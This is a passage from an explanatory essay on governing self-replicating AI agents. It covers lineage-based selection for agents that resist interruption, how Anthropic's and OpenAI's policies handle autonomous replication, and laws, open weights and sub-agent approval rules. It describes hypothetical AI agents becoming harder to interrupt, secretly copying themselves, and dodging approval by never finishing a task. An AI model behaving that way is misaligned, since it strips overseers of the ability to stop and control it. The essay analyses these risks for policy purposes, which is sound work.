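where *S* is how far the parents' average differs from that of the whole population, counting each parent once for every successor, and *h*² is the share of this difference that the successors keep. Suppose the factory's agents run for 20 days on average before somebody interrupts them, while those that leave successors average 26 days. If successors keep half of that difference, the next generation will average 23 days. An inspector with good lineage records could estimate both numbers and would see that the agents were becoming harder to interrupt. The formula wouldn't predict a rare new variant, so a low score would not prove that a system was safe.

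### What developers now promise

AI companies already publish rules about which abilities require extra safeguards, and these rules used to give self-replication more prominence. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. In October 2024 the company decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify stronger safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing but would not automatically require those safeguards.

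Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, and one AI that automates research. None specifically covers self-replication, although a model that secretly copied itself would be relevant to the threshold on misaligned AI.

OpenAI made a similar choice. The areas it formally tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts autonomous replication and adaptation in a lower tier, for abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. In May 2026, OpenAI added a document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, but kept the earlier framework as the foundation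 (OpenAI, 2026).

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to a general approach of "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", especially for autonomous replication. The companies' position was easier to defend when models could barely copy themselves, but Anthropic's leading models now succeed in most of Palisade's trials. Those tests were easy in important ways, but a company that waits until a threat is fully worked out may have little time left to respond.

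The promises have also become more conditional. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

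Laws could solve that problem by binding everyone. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions models that copy themselves as a possible risk, and California's law requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including a model that evades its developer's control. Neither law bans self-replication or puts copying under central control.

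### Borders, open weights and cost

A national law applies only within that country's borders. The Foresight Institute warned that strict rules could put law-abiding countries at a disadvantage, and that a ban which was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. Evasion matters more with replicators than with most products, because a single illegal replicator can copy itself. Jacobstein compares two precedents. Countries violated the treaty against biological weapons on a massive scale, while controls on nuclear weapons have been partly effective, helped by the scarcity of the raw materials. AI partly resembles both. Model weights are as easy to copy as any other file, but advanced chips come from only a few factories, so rules about chips are probably easier to enforce than rules about weights.

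Open-weight models are the hardest case for most of these proposals. A developer can't add a kill switch to files that people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs the model can ignore signatures and lineage records. Governments could restrict future releases, but this would keep useful models from researchers, small companies, and people who don't want to depend on one supplier. Limits on money and computing power would still apply, at least to agents that pay their own expenses.

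It also matters how much people would lose by giving up self-replication. Freitas and Merkle think they would lose very little in the case of medical nanomachines. A device that a factory makes and a doctor injects would be simpler, smaller and more efficient than one that also had to copy itself, and they doubt that regulators would ever approve a self-replicating device for general use. People would lose more with AI agents, because starting sub-agents is a large part of what makes them useful. Even requiring human approval would take a lot of labor. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with an agent that starts 50 sub-agents a day. If a person spent one minute approving each sub-agent, the company would need about 100 people working on approvals full-time.

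Most of those sub-agents finish within minutes and leave nothing behind, so they can't start a lineage. A less demanding rule would require approval only for agents that outlive their task, keep notes for a successor or control an account. If each of the factory's 300 agents started one lasting successor a month, the factory would need about ten approvals a day. The rule would also need a time limit, because otherwise an agent could avoid it by never finishing its task.
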